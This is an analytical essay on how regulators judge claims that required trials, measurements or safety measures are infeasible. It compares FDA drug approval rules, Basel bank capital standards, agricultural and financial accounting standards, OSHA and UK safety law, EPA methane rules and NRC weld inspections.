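Regulators often accept weaker evidence in return for a promise of better evidence later. The longest American record of such promises comes from accelerated approval. FDA approves a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, and the company must then confirm that patients benefit. These companies argue that patients should not have to wait for a full trial, not that the trial is infeasible.

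In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals since 1992. The confirmatory trials for 104 of them were incomplete, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. From 2018 to 2021, two public insurance programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, spent more than $18 billion on 18 of the drugs with overdue trials.

Approval can make a trial harder to run. Patients who can get a drug on prescription may not want to join a study in which they might receive a placebo, and the company has less reason to run the study because it is already selling the drug. A trial that was feasible before approval may therefore become infeasible because the regulator agreed to wait for it. At the end of 2022 Congress allowed FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and made it simpler to withdraw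 drugs whose makers do not carry out the required trials.

Companies have also been slow to study drugs in children. The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 generally requires a company seeking approval for a new drug to test it in children too, though often after FDA has approved it for adults. Thomas Hwang and colleagues reported in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2019 that FDA had required 222 such studies for drugs and new uses it approved from 2007 to 2014. After a median of almost seven years, companies had completed 75 of them, or 34 percent.

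### Children's studies called impossible

A company can ask FDA to waive a children's study if it is "impossible or highly impracticable", for example because the patients are few or scattered. The company must certify that this is the case, and FDA must agree. The Act also allows a partial waiver if the company can't make a version of the drug suitable for a particular age group, such as a syrup for infants, but it must show that "reasonable attempts" to make one have failed.

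Cancer drugs exposed a weakness in these waivers. FDA routinely waived pediatric testing of drugs for lung or prostate cancer because children almost never get those diseases. But many newer drugs attack a particular molecule, and the same molecule may drive a different cancer in children. A company could therefore truthfully say that children almost never get the adult disease, and get a waiver for a drug that might have helped children.

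For applications submitted since August 2020, Congress has required a company with a new cancer drug to study it in children if the drug's molecular target is substantially relevant to a childhood cancer, whatever adult cancer the drug treats. Studies that had counted as impracticable became compulsory, although neither the patients nor the techniques had changed. Whoever defines the required test can therefore settle much of the dispute over feasibility before any company claims that the test is infeasible.

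The Act's largest gap is its exemption for drugs for "orphan" diseases, usually those affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. Companies don't have to study these drugs in children, or show that such studies are infeasible, unless the drugs fall under the cancer provision. The exemption spares FDA many arguments about whether there are too few patients for a trial, but a disease with 150,000 patients could easily have enough children for one.

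### How few patients are too few

In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing drug designed to correct his mutation. A randomised trial was impossible because there was no second patient to compare him with. The FDA has since published several policies on drugs for very small populations, and people disagree about how far these policies should extend beyond such cases.

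FDA began in September 2025 with its *CDER/CBER Rare Disease Evidence Principles (RDEP)*, which describes a process for drugs that correct a known genetic defect in a very small population, generally fewer than 1,000 people in the United States. The disease must also cause rapid deterioration and have no adequate treatment. A company that qualifies can seek approval with one trial in which every patient receives the drug, plus supporting evidence such as laboratory results or records of untreated patients. It has to apply before that trial begins, so it can't wait for a disappointing result and then ask for a lower standard.

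Some specialists thought this changed very little. Paul Kim, an adviser to the National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD), called it "all wrapper and no gift" and a restatement of existing practice (BioSpace, *‘All Wrapper, No Gift’*). Mark Veich, who runs the Advancium Health Network, noted that FDA already accepted trials without a comparison group (BioSpace, *Rare Disease Experts See Futility in FDA’s Proposed Framework*).

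In February 2026 FDA went further with draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*. It covers treatments aimed at the specific biological cause of a severe disease "where a randomized controlled trial typically is not feasible". FDA expects the first study in humans to be the main evidence for approval. The company would compare each patient's progress with the known course of the untreated disease and confirm that the drug had reached its target. If the drug edits genes, FDA might later let the company add versions for other mutations without testing those versions in patients.

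In the draft, FDA says the company "should" explain why it can't run a randomised trial. This looks like a burden of production, but the draft defines "should" as recommended but not required. A company that offered no explanation would still be taking a risk, because the statute requires substantial evidence. The draft does not set a maximum number of patients, a standard of proof for infeasibility or a requirement to attempt recruitment first.

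The National Center for Health Research, a think tank, objected to the missing threshold in *NCHR Written Comment to FDA on the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). It argued that many rare diseases are not rare enough to justify such weak studies, and asked FDA to define "sufficiently small" using international patient numbers where appropriate. This seems right, and the arithmetic of trials offers a starting point. To compare two proportions with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, a trial needs roughly

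n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that do well without and with the drug. If the drug raises that share from 50 to 70 percent, each group needs about 90 patients, or 180 in all. A disease with 1,000 American patients might supply them, though recruiting almost a fifth of all patients would be hard. A disease with 100 could not, unless the trial recruited abroad.

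A trial needs fewer patients when the drug's effect is larger. The raxibacumab experiment gave a clear result with fewer than 40 rabbits. FDA could ask a company to calculate how many patients a trial would need and submit that number with a count of eligible patients, much as a plant puts a price on accuracy under the EU's carbon rules. The calculation would not settle whether giving dying patients a placebo is ethical, but it would let FDA consider that objection separately from a claim that there are too few patients.

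### Whether FDA has loosened the test

Statements by FDA officials have caused more concern than the draft itself. Ropes & Gray reported that Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of FDA's drug centre, said when announcing the draft that the framework "could really apply to any diseases, even common", if they met its criteria. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe, scholars of law and medical ethics, supported the framework for patients with unique or nearly unique mutations. But they found such remarks hard to reconcile with the draft, which asks companies to justify why a randomised trial is infeasible, and warned that a wider scope could inappropriately lower FDA's standards.

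A company with a drug for a common disease could hardly claim that a trial is impossible for lack of patients. It would have to argue that a trial would be unethical or too expensive, or that the biology is so well understood that a trial is unnecessary, which is not a claim of infeasibility.

Some patient groups want a broader framework. NORD asked FDA to clarify that the framework also covers medicines that do not act on genes, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework may exclude patients it aims to help*. These groups have a point, since the cause of a disease does not affect whether there are enough patients for a trial.

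The FDA's decisions were stricter than its officials' remarks suggested, at least until early 2026. Ropes & Gray noted that over the previous year the agency had refused several rare-disease treatments supported by comparisons with untreated patients, and asked for more traditional randomised trials. Companies that treat the guidance as a promise may therefore be disappointed.

The fallback may also have feasibility problems. It depends on good records of untreated patients, and a newly discovered mutation may have no recorded history. The National Center for Health Research pointed out that follow-up studies face the same shortage of patients as the original trial, and that people who have not taken the drug are even harder to find after approval. FDA expects to order such studies for safety, but a promise to gather the missing evidence later is worth less when the obstacle to gathering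 it is permanent.

In June 2026 FDA proposed making one trial with confirmatory evidence the default for all drugs, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA issues revised draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026). The law has allowed this since 1997, but the agency had traditionally expected two convincing trials. FDA would still consider whether a second trial was "ethical and practicable", but it would no longer presume that a company owed one. This is closer to how safety studies work after approval, where the agency has to explain why it wants more.

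On 14 October 2026 FDA announced another review of its approach to rare diseases. FDA (2026) said that the new framework would consider what evidence companies can "realistically" generate in small populations, while maintaining rigorous standards. It held a public meeting two weeks later. If FDA builds feasibility into the approval standard in this way, it will still need a rule for deciding whose estimate of what is realistic prevails.

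## Assets that banks and farms cannot value

When a bank can't find out what an investment fund owns, it has to hold enough capital to cover the loss of its whole investment in the fund, whatever the reason. Bank supervisors therefore don't have to judge whether the bank could have found out, whereas drug regulators have to judge whether a company really can't run a trial.

The rule comes from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards for banks, which countries then write into their own laws. Each bank must have a minimum amount of capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses before depositors lose anything. The basic minimum is 8 percent of the bank's risk-weighted assets, which the bank calculates by multiplying the value of each asset by a risk weight. A $10 million loan with a weight of 100 percent therefore requires $800,000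 of capital, and a safer loan of the same size with a weight of 20 percent requires $160,000.

### Looking inside a fund

The Basel Committee's *Equity investments in funds* covers stakes in funds that a bank holds outside its trading business. The preferred method is to look through the fund and risk-weight its assets as if the bank owned them directly. A bank must do this if the fund reports its holdings in enough detail and at least as often as the bank reports, and an independent party, such as the custodian bank, verifies them. A bank that lacks the data for the calculation can rely on a third party's, but it must multiply the resulting risk weight by 1.2.

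If the fund doesn't meet those conditions, the bank can work from the fund's mandate, which limits what the manager may buy. The bank must assume that the manager has invested as much as the mandate allows in the assets with the highest capital requirements. If neither method is feasible, the bank applies a risk weight of 1,250 percent.

Suppose a bank has a $10 million stake in a fund that has no debts and holds only bonds weighted at 20 percent. The fund's mandate lets the manager put up to 40 percent of the money into corporate bonds of any quality, which are weighted at 150 percent. The rest must go into bonds weighted at 20 percent.

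| What the bank can do | Risk weight | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Look through to the bonds itself | 20% | $160,000 |
| Rely on someone else's look-through calculation | 24% | $192,000 |
| Use only the mandate | 72% | $576,000 |
| None of these | 1,250% | $10,000,000 |

The last figure equals the whole investment because 8 percent of 1,250 percent is 100 percent. The bank needs 62.5 times as much capital for the same fund as it would if it could see the bonds. Most banks must also keep a buffer above the 8 percent minimum. With a buffer of 2.5 percentage points, the requirement rises to about $13.1 million, which is more than the bank paid for its stake.

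The standard does not define "feasible" and has little need to. A bank that cannot see a fund's holdings gets the same treatment whether the fund's manager refused to answer its questions or the bank never asked, and no bank would gain by falsely claiming that it can't see them. A bank might gain by exaggerating how much it can see, so the burden of production falls on banks that want to use the better method. One of the checks looks weak, because in some cases the fund's own management company can verify the holdings.

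The rule also doesn't need an explicit duty to return to the preferred method, since a bank that obtains better information has an incentive to use it and hold less capital. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) explains in its version of the rule that each successive method is more conservative so that banks have an incentive to manage their risks better.

The Basel Committee is stricter about funds that invest in other funds. A bank may use the mandate method for a fund and for any fund that the first fund owns. At the next level down, the bank may look through to the assets only if it also did so at the level above. Otherwise it must apply the 1,250 percent weight. This prevents a bank from basing one assumption on another.

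The main weakness is that the bank is penalized for lacking information that the fund manager holds. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) describes this problem in a related rule for funds that banks hold for trading. Managers worry about confidentiality and have little incentive to reveal their holdings in detail, so banks often must use a conservative treatment. From 2027 to 2029, the Commission would let a bank look through a fund if the bank can see at least half of the holdings and treats the rest more conservatively. This seems better than the all-or-nothing version because a bank that obtains part of the information gets part of the benefit.

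### Counting real prices

The Basel Committee relies on a data test for risks in banks' trading businesses. A trading desk can calculate its capital with a standard formula or, if the supervisor approves, with the bank's own model. The model estimates expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of cases. It needs a history for each risk factor, meaning a market price or rate that affects the value of the desk's positions. If something rarely trades, the bank might have to guess much of that history.

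Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a risk factor is therefore "modellable" only if the bank can find enough real prices for it. The bank can pass in either of two ways, and only one price a day counts:

- It finds at least 24 real prices in a year, with no 90-day period containing fewer than four.
- It finds at least 100 real prices in the previous 12 months.

A real price can come from the bank's own trade, a verifiable trade between other parties, or a committed quote, meaning a price at which the quoting party must be willing to trade. Valuations don't count. The bank may buy price data from a vendor, but an auditor must have checked that the data are valid. Even if a risk factor passes the test, the bank must still show that its data suit the model, and the supervisor can exclude the factor if they do not.

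The original 2016 version of the test was stricter in one respect, because it required 24 prices a year with no more than a month between them, according to Clarus' *FRTB Risk Factor Eligibility Test (RFET)*. Any count will produce some odd results. Under the present version, a bond passes if it trades on two days every month, or if it trades on 100 days between January and May and then stops, but it fails if it trades on 40 days between January and June and then stops.

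The test does not take into account why prices are missing or what it would cost to find more, whereas the carbon-market formula weighs the price of a meter against the value of accuracy. The bank has some discretion in grouping its data and can make the test easier to pass by counting prices for similar maturities together in a broad category. However, the coarser model may do worse on a separate test of how well it matches the desk's actual profits and losses.

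### The price of too few prices

If a risk factor fails the test, the bank must calculate the loss from that factor in a stress scenario and hold capital against it. Another chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires the scenario to be at least as prudent as the model and to assume that the bank needs at least 20 days to get out of the position. This assumed period, called the liquidity horizon, is normally 10 days for some of the most heavily traded assets. Expected shortfall grows with the square root of the horizon, so doubling the horizon raises the charge by about 41 percent.

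The bank also gets less credit for diversification. For most factors that fail, the combined charge is

charge = √[0.36 × (L₁ + L₂ + …)² + 0.64 × (L₁² + L₂² + …)]

where each L is the stress loss from one factor. Suppose a bank has ten such factors with a stress loss of $1 million each. If they moved independently, the usual way of combining them would give about $3.2 million, but the formula gives about $6.5 million. For risks that are specific to one company's shares or bonds, the bank can use the lower figure if it shows the supervisor that the risks really are independent.

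If the bank can't produce a scenario that the supervisor accepts, it must use the maximum possible loss. For a bond it owns, that is the bond's full value, so the result is much like the 1,250 percent weight for an opaque fund. Unlike the fund rule, this one requires the supervisor to accept the bank's scenario.

Banks object that markets can fail the test because they are quiet, even if they are safe. The test measures how often something trades, not how much its price moves. A sound company's bonds may fail because their owners keep them until they mature, while a highly volatile share passes easily. The European Commission acknowledged that new bonds might fail for their first 12 months, however easily they trade, because the test requires a year of prices.

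The complaint about new bonds seems plainly right. The broader complaint is only partly right, because a calm price history is weak evidence of safety when it contains few prices. A bond that has traded twice in a year at nearly the same price may be stable, or may be one that nobody would buy in a crisis. The European Banking Authority's *Final RTS on criteria for assessing risk factor modellability* (2020) gives this reason for the test and describes the aim as ensuring that the factors in a model are sufficiently liquid and observable.

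A crisis can also make many factors fail at once by stopping trading across a whole market. In the most extraordinary circumstances, the Basel Committee lets supervisors treat such factors as modellable, but it says this should not lower capital requirements.

### Banks that gave up on the model

The test is part of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, a package that the Basel Committee's members originally agreed to apply from 2022. Canada and Japan have applied it, but the three jurisdictions with many of the largest trading banks had not finished implementing it by late 2026, and all three had moved to soften the test.

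| Jurisdiction | Timetable | Change to the test |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 1 January 2027, after two postponements | Two real prices would be enough until the end of 2029 |
| UK | 1 January 2027 for the standard formula, 1 January 2028 for models | Regulator consulted in June 2026 on easing the treatment of thinly traded activity |
| US | New proposal in March 2026, with no start date | A new category of non-modellable factor with a lighter charge |

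The UK dates come from Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* (2026), and MLex's *UK prudential watchdog sets out plans for market risk internal model approach* (2026) describes the consultation. The US details come from EY's *US Basel III Proposal* (2026). According to MLex's *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council had three months from June to oppose the EU change, with a possible three-month extension. LexBlog reported that they were still examining it in August.

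The EU change is more interesting than it first appears, because the Commission would replace a pass or fail with a sliding scale. A bank with only a few prices could put the factor in its model, but would have to divide 250 by the number of prices and use the next longer standard horizon. For a factor that would normally have a 10-day horizon, this gives:

| Real prices found | 250 divided by that number | Horizon used | Capital compared with a 10-day horizon |
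|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 | 20 days | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 25 | 40 days | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 50 | 60 days | 2.4 times |
| 3 | 83 | 120 days | 3.5 times |

The last column considers the factor on its own. A bank that finds a few more prices can get a lower charge, whereas under the original test it gains nothing until it reaches the threshold. But three prices a year are very little evidence of how an asset behaves, and a longer horizon does not make the estimate more reliable.

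The European Commission's main reason for the change was competition. In *Commission adopts temporary adjustments* (2026), Commissioner Maria Luís Albuquerque said that Europe's banks must be able to compete on equal terms with foreign ones. The Commission also cited problems with the test itself. Factors that failed it were adding more to capital requirements than expected, which banks saw as a major obstacle to using models. Because few banks used models, data vendors had not developed services to help banks pass, and this made models even less attractive.

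The test has probably driven some banks away from the method it was meant to protect. No desk has to use a model, so a bank that finds the requirements too onerous can switch to the standard formula. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that UBS and Bank of Montreal did so. A conservative default encourages better measurement only if firms have no easier way to avoid it, and banks can avoid it by using the standard formula.

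Using the standard formula can be expensive for banks. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, estimated the effect of the American proposal with input from the eight US banks that regulators class as important to the global financial system. According to ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026), these banks' capital for market risk would rise by about 89 percent if they used the standard formula throughout, but by only about 30 percent if they kept their currently approved models. ISDA represents the banks that would pay, so its figures deserve some caution. The modellability test also seems to be a fairly small part of the banks' problem. ISDA estimates that its proposed fix for the new category of factor would reduce risk-weighted assets by about $6 billion, compared with $22 billion for giving more credit for diversification on desks without models.

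Loosening the test may therefore not bring many banks back to using models. The EU's temporary relief had done little to encourage their use, Bautzer (2026) reported in October in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*. The Commission had already announced that it would start work on permanent changes, Wilkes (2026) reported in May in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*. But risk managers expect even an American-style reform to increase the use of models only slightly, according to Wilkes (2026) in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*.

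### Salmon, forests and the presumption of fair value

Farms face a milder rule under International Accounting Standard 41, *Agriculture*, which the IASB's predecessor issued in 2001. The standard requires companies to report living assets such as cattle, farmed salmon and timber at fair value, less the cost of selling them. Fair value is roughly the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale. It lets a company that plants a pine forest report gains as the trees grow. Under ordinary cost accounting, the company would show almost no gain for decades and then a large profit in the year it felled the trees.

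Under IAS 41, companies must presume that they can measure fair value reliably. A company can rebut the presumption only if no quoted market price is available and other estimates of fair value are "clearly unreliable". It then reports the asset at cost, less depreciation and any impairment (a write-down for a lasting loss of value). It must return to fair value once reliable measurement becomes possible. The exception does not cover harvested produce, such as felled logs or picked grapes.

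The company can rebut the presumption only when it first records the asset. Once it has reported a herd at fair value, it has to keep doing so until it sells the animals. The standard-setters feared that companies would otherwise claim fair value was unreliable whenever prices fell. The rule is a good way to prevent such claims, and it would suit other infeasibility clauses, because a company has to commit itself before it knows whether the measurement will be favorable.

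A company that rebuts the presumption must explain why it can't measure fair value reliably. It must also, if possible, give a range within which fair value is highly likely to lie. For example, a forestry company that can't put a single reliable value on its trees may still be able to report that they are probably worth between €20 million and €30 million. Investors would learn more from that range than from the cost of the seedlings.

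The company's managers make the initial judgement, and an auditor whom the company pays decides whether to accept it. The company therefore bears the burden of persuasion, but a public authority may never review its case. Falling back on cost accounting is inexpensive and may even be attractive, since it avoids valuation fees and keeps swings in market prices out of reported profits.

Practice varies between countries, which suggests that it depends on more than the difficulty of measurement. Charles Elad and Kathleen Herbohn studied the standard in Australia, France and the United Kingdom for the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland in 2011. They found that cost accounting was much more common among companies in France than in the other two countries. Vines and trees may be harder to value in some places than in others, but national habit is also a plausible explanation, because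 French accounting has traditionally relied on cost.

Companies that rebut the presumption usually explain that no active market exists for their plants or animals. The test also requires them to show that other methods, such as estimating future income from the asset, would be clearly unreliable. Elad and Herbohn found that companies using fair value relied on different methods, including market prices, outside valuers and cash flow forecasts. This finding supports both sides of the argument, because other companies do produce estimates, but those estimates are hard to compare.

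Older studies are also an imperfect guide to present practice because the IASB changed the preferred method for one large group of assets. Since 2016, companies have accounted for plants that bear crops for several years, such as oil palms and grapevines, much like machinery, and may report them at cost without having to rebut the presumption that fair value can be measured reliably. Investors had told the board that fair values for these plants were of limited use. Mature vines often have no market separate from the land they grow in, so the change probably removed many of the most reasonable claims of infeasibility, along with some weaker ones.

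### The end of the cost exception for private shares

The IASB went further with shares that don't trade on an exchange. An older standard, IAS 39, let a company report these shares at cost if it could not measure their fair value reliably. IFRS 9, which became mandatory for most companies in 2018, removed that exception. The board considered fair value more useful to investors and wanted simpler rules, though it acknowledged that valuing small private companies could be difficult and expensive.

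IFRS 9 still lets a company use cost as an estimate of fair value in limited circumstances, for example when there is too little recent information, or when the possible values cover a wide range and cost is the best estimate within it. The company must watch for signs that cost is no longer a good estimate, such as results well below budget or a sale of new shares at a different price.

A company that paid €1 million for a stake in a start-up might report €1 million under either standard. Reporting that figure under IAS 39 meant claiming that nobody could reliably measure the stake's value. Under IFRS 9, the company is instead claiming that the stake is worth about €1 million, and an auditor can test that claim against any evidence that emerges. The change makes it harder for a company to ignore bad news, but it can also make a very uncertain figure look precise.

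US rule-makers kept a version of the exception. A company may report shares without a readily available price at cost less impairment, but it must update the figure when it sees an orderly sale of the same or similar shares in the same company. Until then, it does not have to estimate a current price.

### What an honest firm pays

The Basel fund rule is hardest on a firm that truly cannot measure. A bank that did all it could to get information from a secretive manager faces the same charge as one that made no effort. This is tolerable mainly because banks don't have to own opaque funds. A bank that finds the charge excessive can usually sell its stake or decline to buy one, and the threat of losing investors gives the manager some reason to disclose more.

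An honest trading desk has less control over its situation, because it can't make other people trade a bond more often. Under the original test, it must pay the extra charge, switch to the standard formula or leave the market. If enough banks leave, bonds that seldom trade will trade even less. The companies that issued them may also have to pay more to borrow because of the missing data, though they had no say in how banks measure risk.

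An honest farm that can't measure fair value only has to explain why, satisfy its auditor and report its animals or trees at cost. But investors can't easily tell it apart from a farm that could have measured fair value and preferred smoother profits. A penalty as large as the fund rule's would be absurd for a fish farmer, who can't avoid owning fish. Requiring a range of likely values is a fairer way to test whether the farmer has tried to value them, because an honest farm can usually supply one.

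## Who judges a claim of infeasibility

Under most safety rules, unlike the Basel rule for opaque funds, somebody has to decide whether a claim of infeasibility is true. This may be the company itself, an engineer it pays, the regulator, a panel of experts or a court. Many disputes over who decides concern protective measures, such as guardrails, rather than measurements, but the difficulty is the same because whoever judges the claim usually knows less about the site than the company does.

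### Proving that nothing else would have worked

The US Department of Labor writes and enforces workplace safety standards, but a separate agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), hears disputes. One of its judges holds a hearing much like a trial, and up to three commissioners may review the result. The loser can then take the case to a federal appeals court.

An employer that broke a standard can plead infeasibility, but it must prove both that the required measure was infeasible and that it either protected its workers another way or had no feasible way to do so. For example, a builder that proves guardrails wouldn't fit still loses if it could have hung a safety net but didn't.

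OSHRC took years to settle on this test. It originally required an employer to prove "impossibility", a stricter standard. In a case about an unguarded machine at the firm York Heel of Maine, OSHRC had to decide which side must prove impossibility. Its precedents from that period put the burden on the employer.

The leading disputes involved Dun-Par, a company that put up formwork, the temporary moulds into which builders pour concrete. In OSHRC's *Dun-Par Engineered Form Company*, an inspector saw eight employees tearing down formwork without guardrails on the fifth floor of a building, and the company said guardrails were "impossible" to erect there. In 1986 the commission changed the test from impossibility to infeasibility, which let employers argue from what was practical on a building site. It also shifted half of the burden of proof to the Secretary of Labor, who had to prove that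 a feasible alternative existed.

The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the change in the burden in 1988. When the case came back, OSHRC found that Dun-Par had not shown that safety nets and catch platforms were infeasible, so the company lost. OSHRC expressed no view on whether nets are feasible in building construction generally. The burden of persuasion decided the outcome because the record did not settle the engineering question. The unfairness to Dun-Par was limited because, as OSHRC noted, its precedents had put this burden on employers at the time of the original hearing, and Dun-Par had acknowledged this.

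For a few years the commission (OSHRC) kept its own rule in other cases, so the burden could depend on which appeals court covered the employer. In 1991 it dropped that rule and put both parts of the proof on the employer in *Secretary of Labor v. Seibel Modern Manufacturing & Welding Corporation*, a case about eye protection for welders' helpers.

Courts still describe the test differently. In the First Circuit's *Harry C. Crooker & Sons, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Review Commission* (2008), the employer had to prove that compliance was "impossible" or would make the work impossible. The Ninth Circuit, following a 1994 commission decision, asks whether the measure was "technologically or economically infeasible". On a literal reading, an employer that could comply only at ruinous expense has a defence in California but not in Maine. The judges may not have intended any difference,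 but a careful employer in Maine would not rely on that possibility.

A court can also reject a claim for reasons unrelated to its truth. In a case that reached the Fifth Circuit (2019), Excel argued that nobody could have steered a lifesaving skiff under a dock to rescue a worker, Luis Gonzalez. The OSHRC judge held that Excel had abandoned this defence by leaving it out of the parties' joint pre-hearing statement, and considered the evidence only as an alternative ground for rejecting it. Such rules keep trials orderly, but they make courts an unreliable source of knowledge about what is feasible.

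Hearings let each side cross-examine the other's engineer, which is a strength. Their main drawback is that a judge hears the claim after an inspection or an accident, when the workers have already gone without the guardrail. A commission can also become unable to decide cases. For more than two years from April 2023, OSHRC had too few members to do so.

### A British jury decides

British employers must ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", and breaking that duty is a crime. English courts excuse an employer from a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk. *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* requires the accused to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

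This is unusual in criminal law, where the prosecution normally has to prove everything. A defendant named Davies challenged it after a reversing JCB digger crushed one of his self-employed subcontractors to death. The trial judge had told the jury that Davies bore a "legal burden", the British term for the burden of persuasion, and had to prove his claim on the balance of probabilities. Davies argued that this violated the presumption of innocence and that the court should read section 40 as imposing only an "evidential burden", or burden of production. Once he had produced some evidence for his claim, the prosecution would then have had to disprove it.

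The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002). According to the court's later judgment on The National Archives site, it accepted that section 40 makes "some inroad" into the presumption of innocence but found this justified. The prosecution must first prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached the safety standard, which the judges said was not a formality. The defendant faced no threat of prison. The court also thought enforcement would be impossible if prosecutors had to prove what the employer could have done.

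The last reason is a prediction by judges, not a finding from data. It seems right for a small building site, where the employer knows how the work was organised and the prosecutor arrives afterwards. It is weaker for a big factory that inspectors often visit.

Parliament weakened another of the reasons in 2008, when it made prison available for most of these offences. A 2021 case involving a company, AH Ltd, raised a fresh challenge. *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions* (Green, 2021) describes that challenge as disturbing what had looked like settled law. The Court of Appeal kept the legal burden on the accused. The objection about prison has more force for an individual than for a company, which can't be imprisoned.

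Before *Davies*, Crown Court judges had reached conflicting decisions about section 40, according to the law firm CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*. The appeal settled who bears the burden, but not what is practicable. Juries don't give reasons, so an employer reading about an acquittal can't tell whether the jury thought a reversing alarm was too expensive or acquitted out of sympathy for the defendant.

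### The engineer's signature

A regulator that lacks the staff to visit every site may let an engineer certify a claim of infeasibility. EPA did this in 2016 for oil and gas sites, many of which use small gas-driven pumps that vent methane. It required owners to send that gas to a control device, such as a flare, or back into the process. Owners were exempt if a professional engineer certified that this was technically infeasible. EPA did not allow the exemption at newly built sites, because their owners could design them to avoid the problem.

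Industry groups asked EPA to reconsider. EPA's *Oil and Natural Gas Sector* (2020) let an in-house engineer with expertise in the pump sign the certificate instead, and extended the exemption to new sites. EPA reasoned that an employee may understand the site's design better than an outsider. It conceded that an owner could probably design a new site with suitable controls in nearly all cases, but said it could not account for every scenario.

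It also explained that the engineer should consider only control devices that the site needs anyway, not one the owner could install just for the pump. Under this definition, an engineer can truthfully certify that capture is infeasible at a site where $50,000 of equipment would make it easy.

EPA's estimates of the effects of its 2020 changes do little to settle the dispute over who should sign, because they combine the certificate changes with looser requirements for finding leaks. EPA estimated that the changes together would save companies about $750 million from 2021 to 2030, at a 7 percent discount rate, and would forgo 450,000 short tons of methane reductions. The looser leak requirements presumably account for most of the savings and most of the forgone reductions.

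The two kinds of engineer are also more alike than the dispute suggests. The owner chooses and pays both. The 2016 rule defined a professional engineer by licence and competence, so a licensed employee could already sign. In 2020 EPA mainly dropped the requirement for a licence, which a state board can revoke if the engineer signs something false.

Choosing the engineer may matter more than employing one. Suppose that each outside engineer has a 20 percent chance of certifying a claim that is false, and that an owner can quietly ask five of them. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one will sign is

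1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 67 percent

Requiring owners to disclose every engineer they had consulted would remove much of this advantage, and so would assigning them an engineer.

There is good evidence that assignment works, but it comes from pollution audits rather than claims of infeasibility. Factories in Gujarat, India, normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid from a common fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from assignment alone.

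In 2024 EPA, under a different administration, gave certificates a larger role but did not return to its 2016 position. A new rule covered associated gas, which comes up a well with oil and is often burned. Owners had to sell the gas, use it or put it back underground. At some wells they could burn it if every alternative was technically infeasible, but they had to analyse each alternative and have the analysis certified by a professional engineer or "another qualified individual" with relevant expertise. For the newest wells, EPA planned to end routine burning without an exception for infeasibility.

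Much of this may soon be irrelevant, because in October 2026 EPA proposed to make burning the gas at 95 percent efficiency the standard again. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that getting all the gas to a sales line "is not possible in all producing areas", and cites the exemptions in the 2024 rule as a reason to doubt that rule. The comment period runs until December 18, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA extends comment period on oil and gas proposal by two days* (2026). If EPA adopts the proposal, it will accept for the whole industry a claim that owners now have to prove for each well. The fact that some wells can't reach a pipeline is a reason to exempt those wells, but it is little reason to change the standard for wells that can.

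EPA handled a narrower claim better in April 2026. It required companies to monitor whether the gas going to a flare is rich enough to burn properly, and they had argued that this was unnecessary and technically infeasible. They submitted data in which more than 99 percent of readings already met the minimum. EPA's *Reconsideration of Standards of Performance for New, Reconstructed, and Modified Sources* (2026) dropped the monitoring for gas known to be rich but kept it where operators add inert gases, which dilute the fuel. It also made a small exception that lets operators sample for less than an hour if they judge that low or intermittent flow makes a full hour infeasible. They must report the time used and the reason.

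### Welds that a probe can't reach

American nuclear plants must inspect their welds over successive ten-year intervals, under a code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Many welds need a volumetric examination, usually with ultrasound, to find cracks inside the metal. If a nozzle or support keeps the probe from reaching part of a weld, a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.55a, requires the plant to ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for relief on the ground that full coverage is impractical, rather than rely on an engineer's signature.

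The review described in NRC's *Millstone Power Station, Unit No. 3* (2016) took almost 11 months. Dominion, which ran the Connecticut plant, had examined what it could reach during its third ten-year interval. On July 30, 2015, it filed five requests, citing physical obstructions. It added information in November 2015 and March 2016, presumably because the staff had questions. The NRC issued its letter on June 24, 2016.

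In such a review, according to Courthouse News, the staff look at what limited the examination, whether that kind of weld is prone to known forms of damage, what would happen if it failed, and whether other inspections could compensate. For a weld joining a branch to a larger pipe, NRC staff studied drawings of the joint and concluded that full coverage was impractical because of the joint's shape and because it could be reached from only one side. To get full coverage, the plant would have had to modify the design, which the staff called a significant burden.

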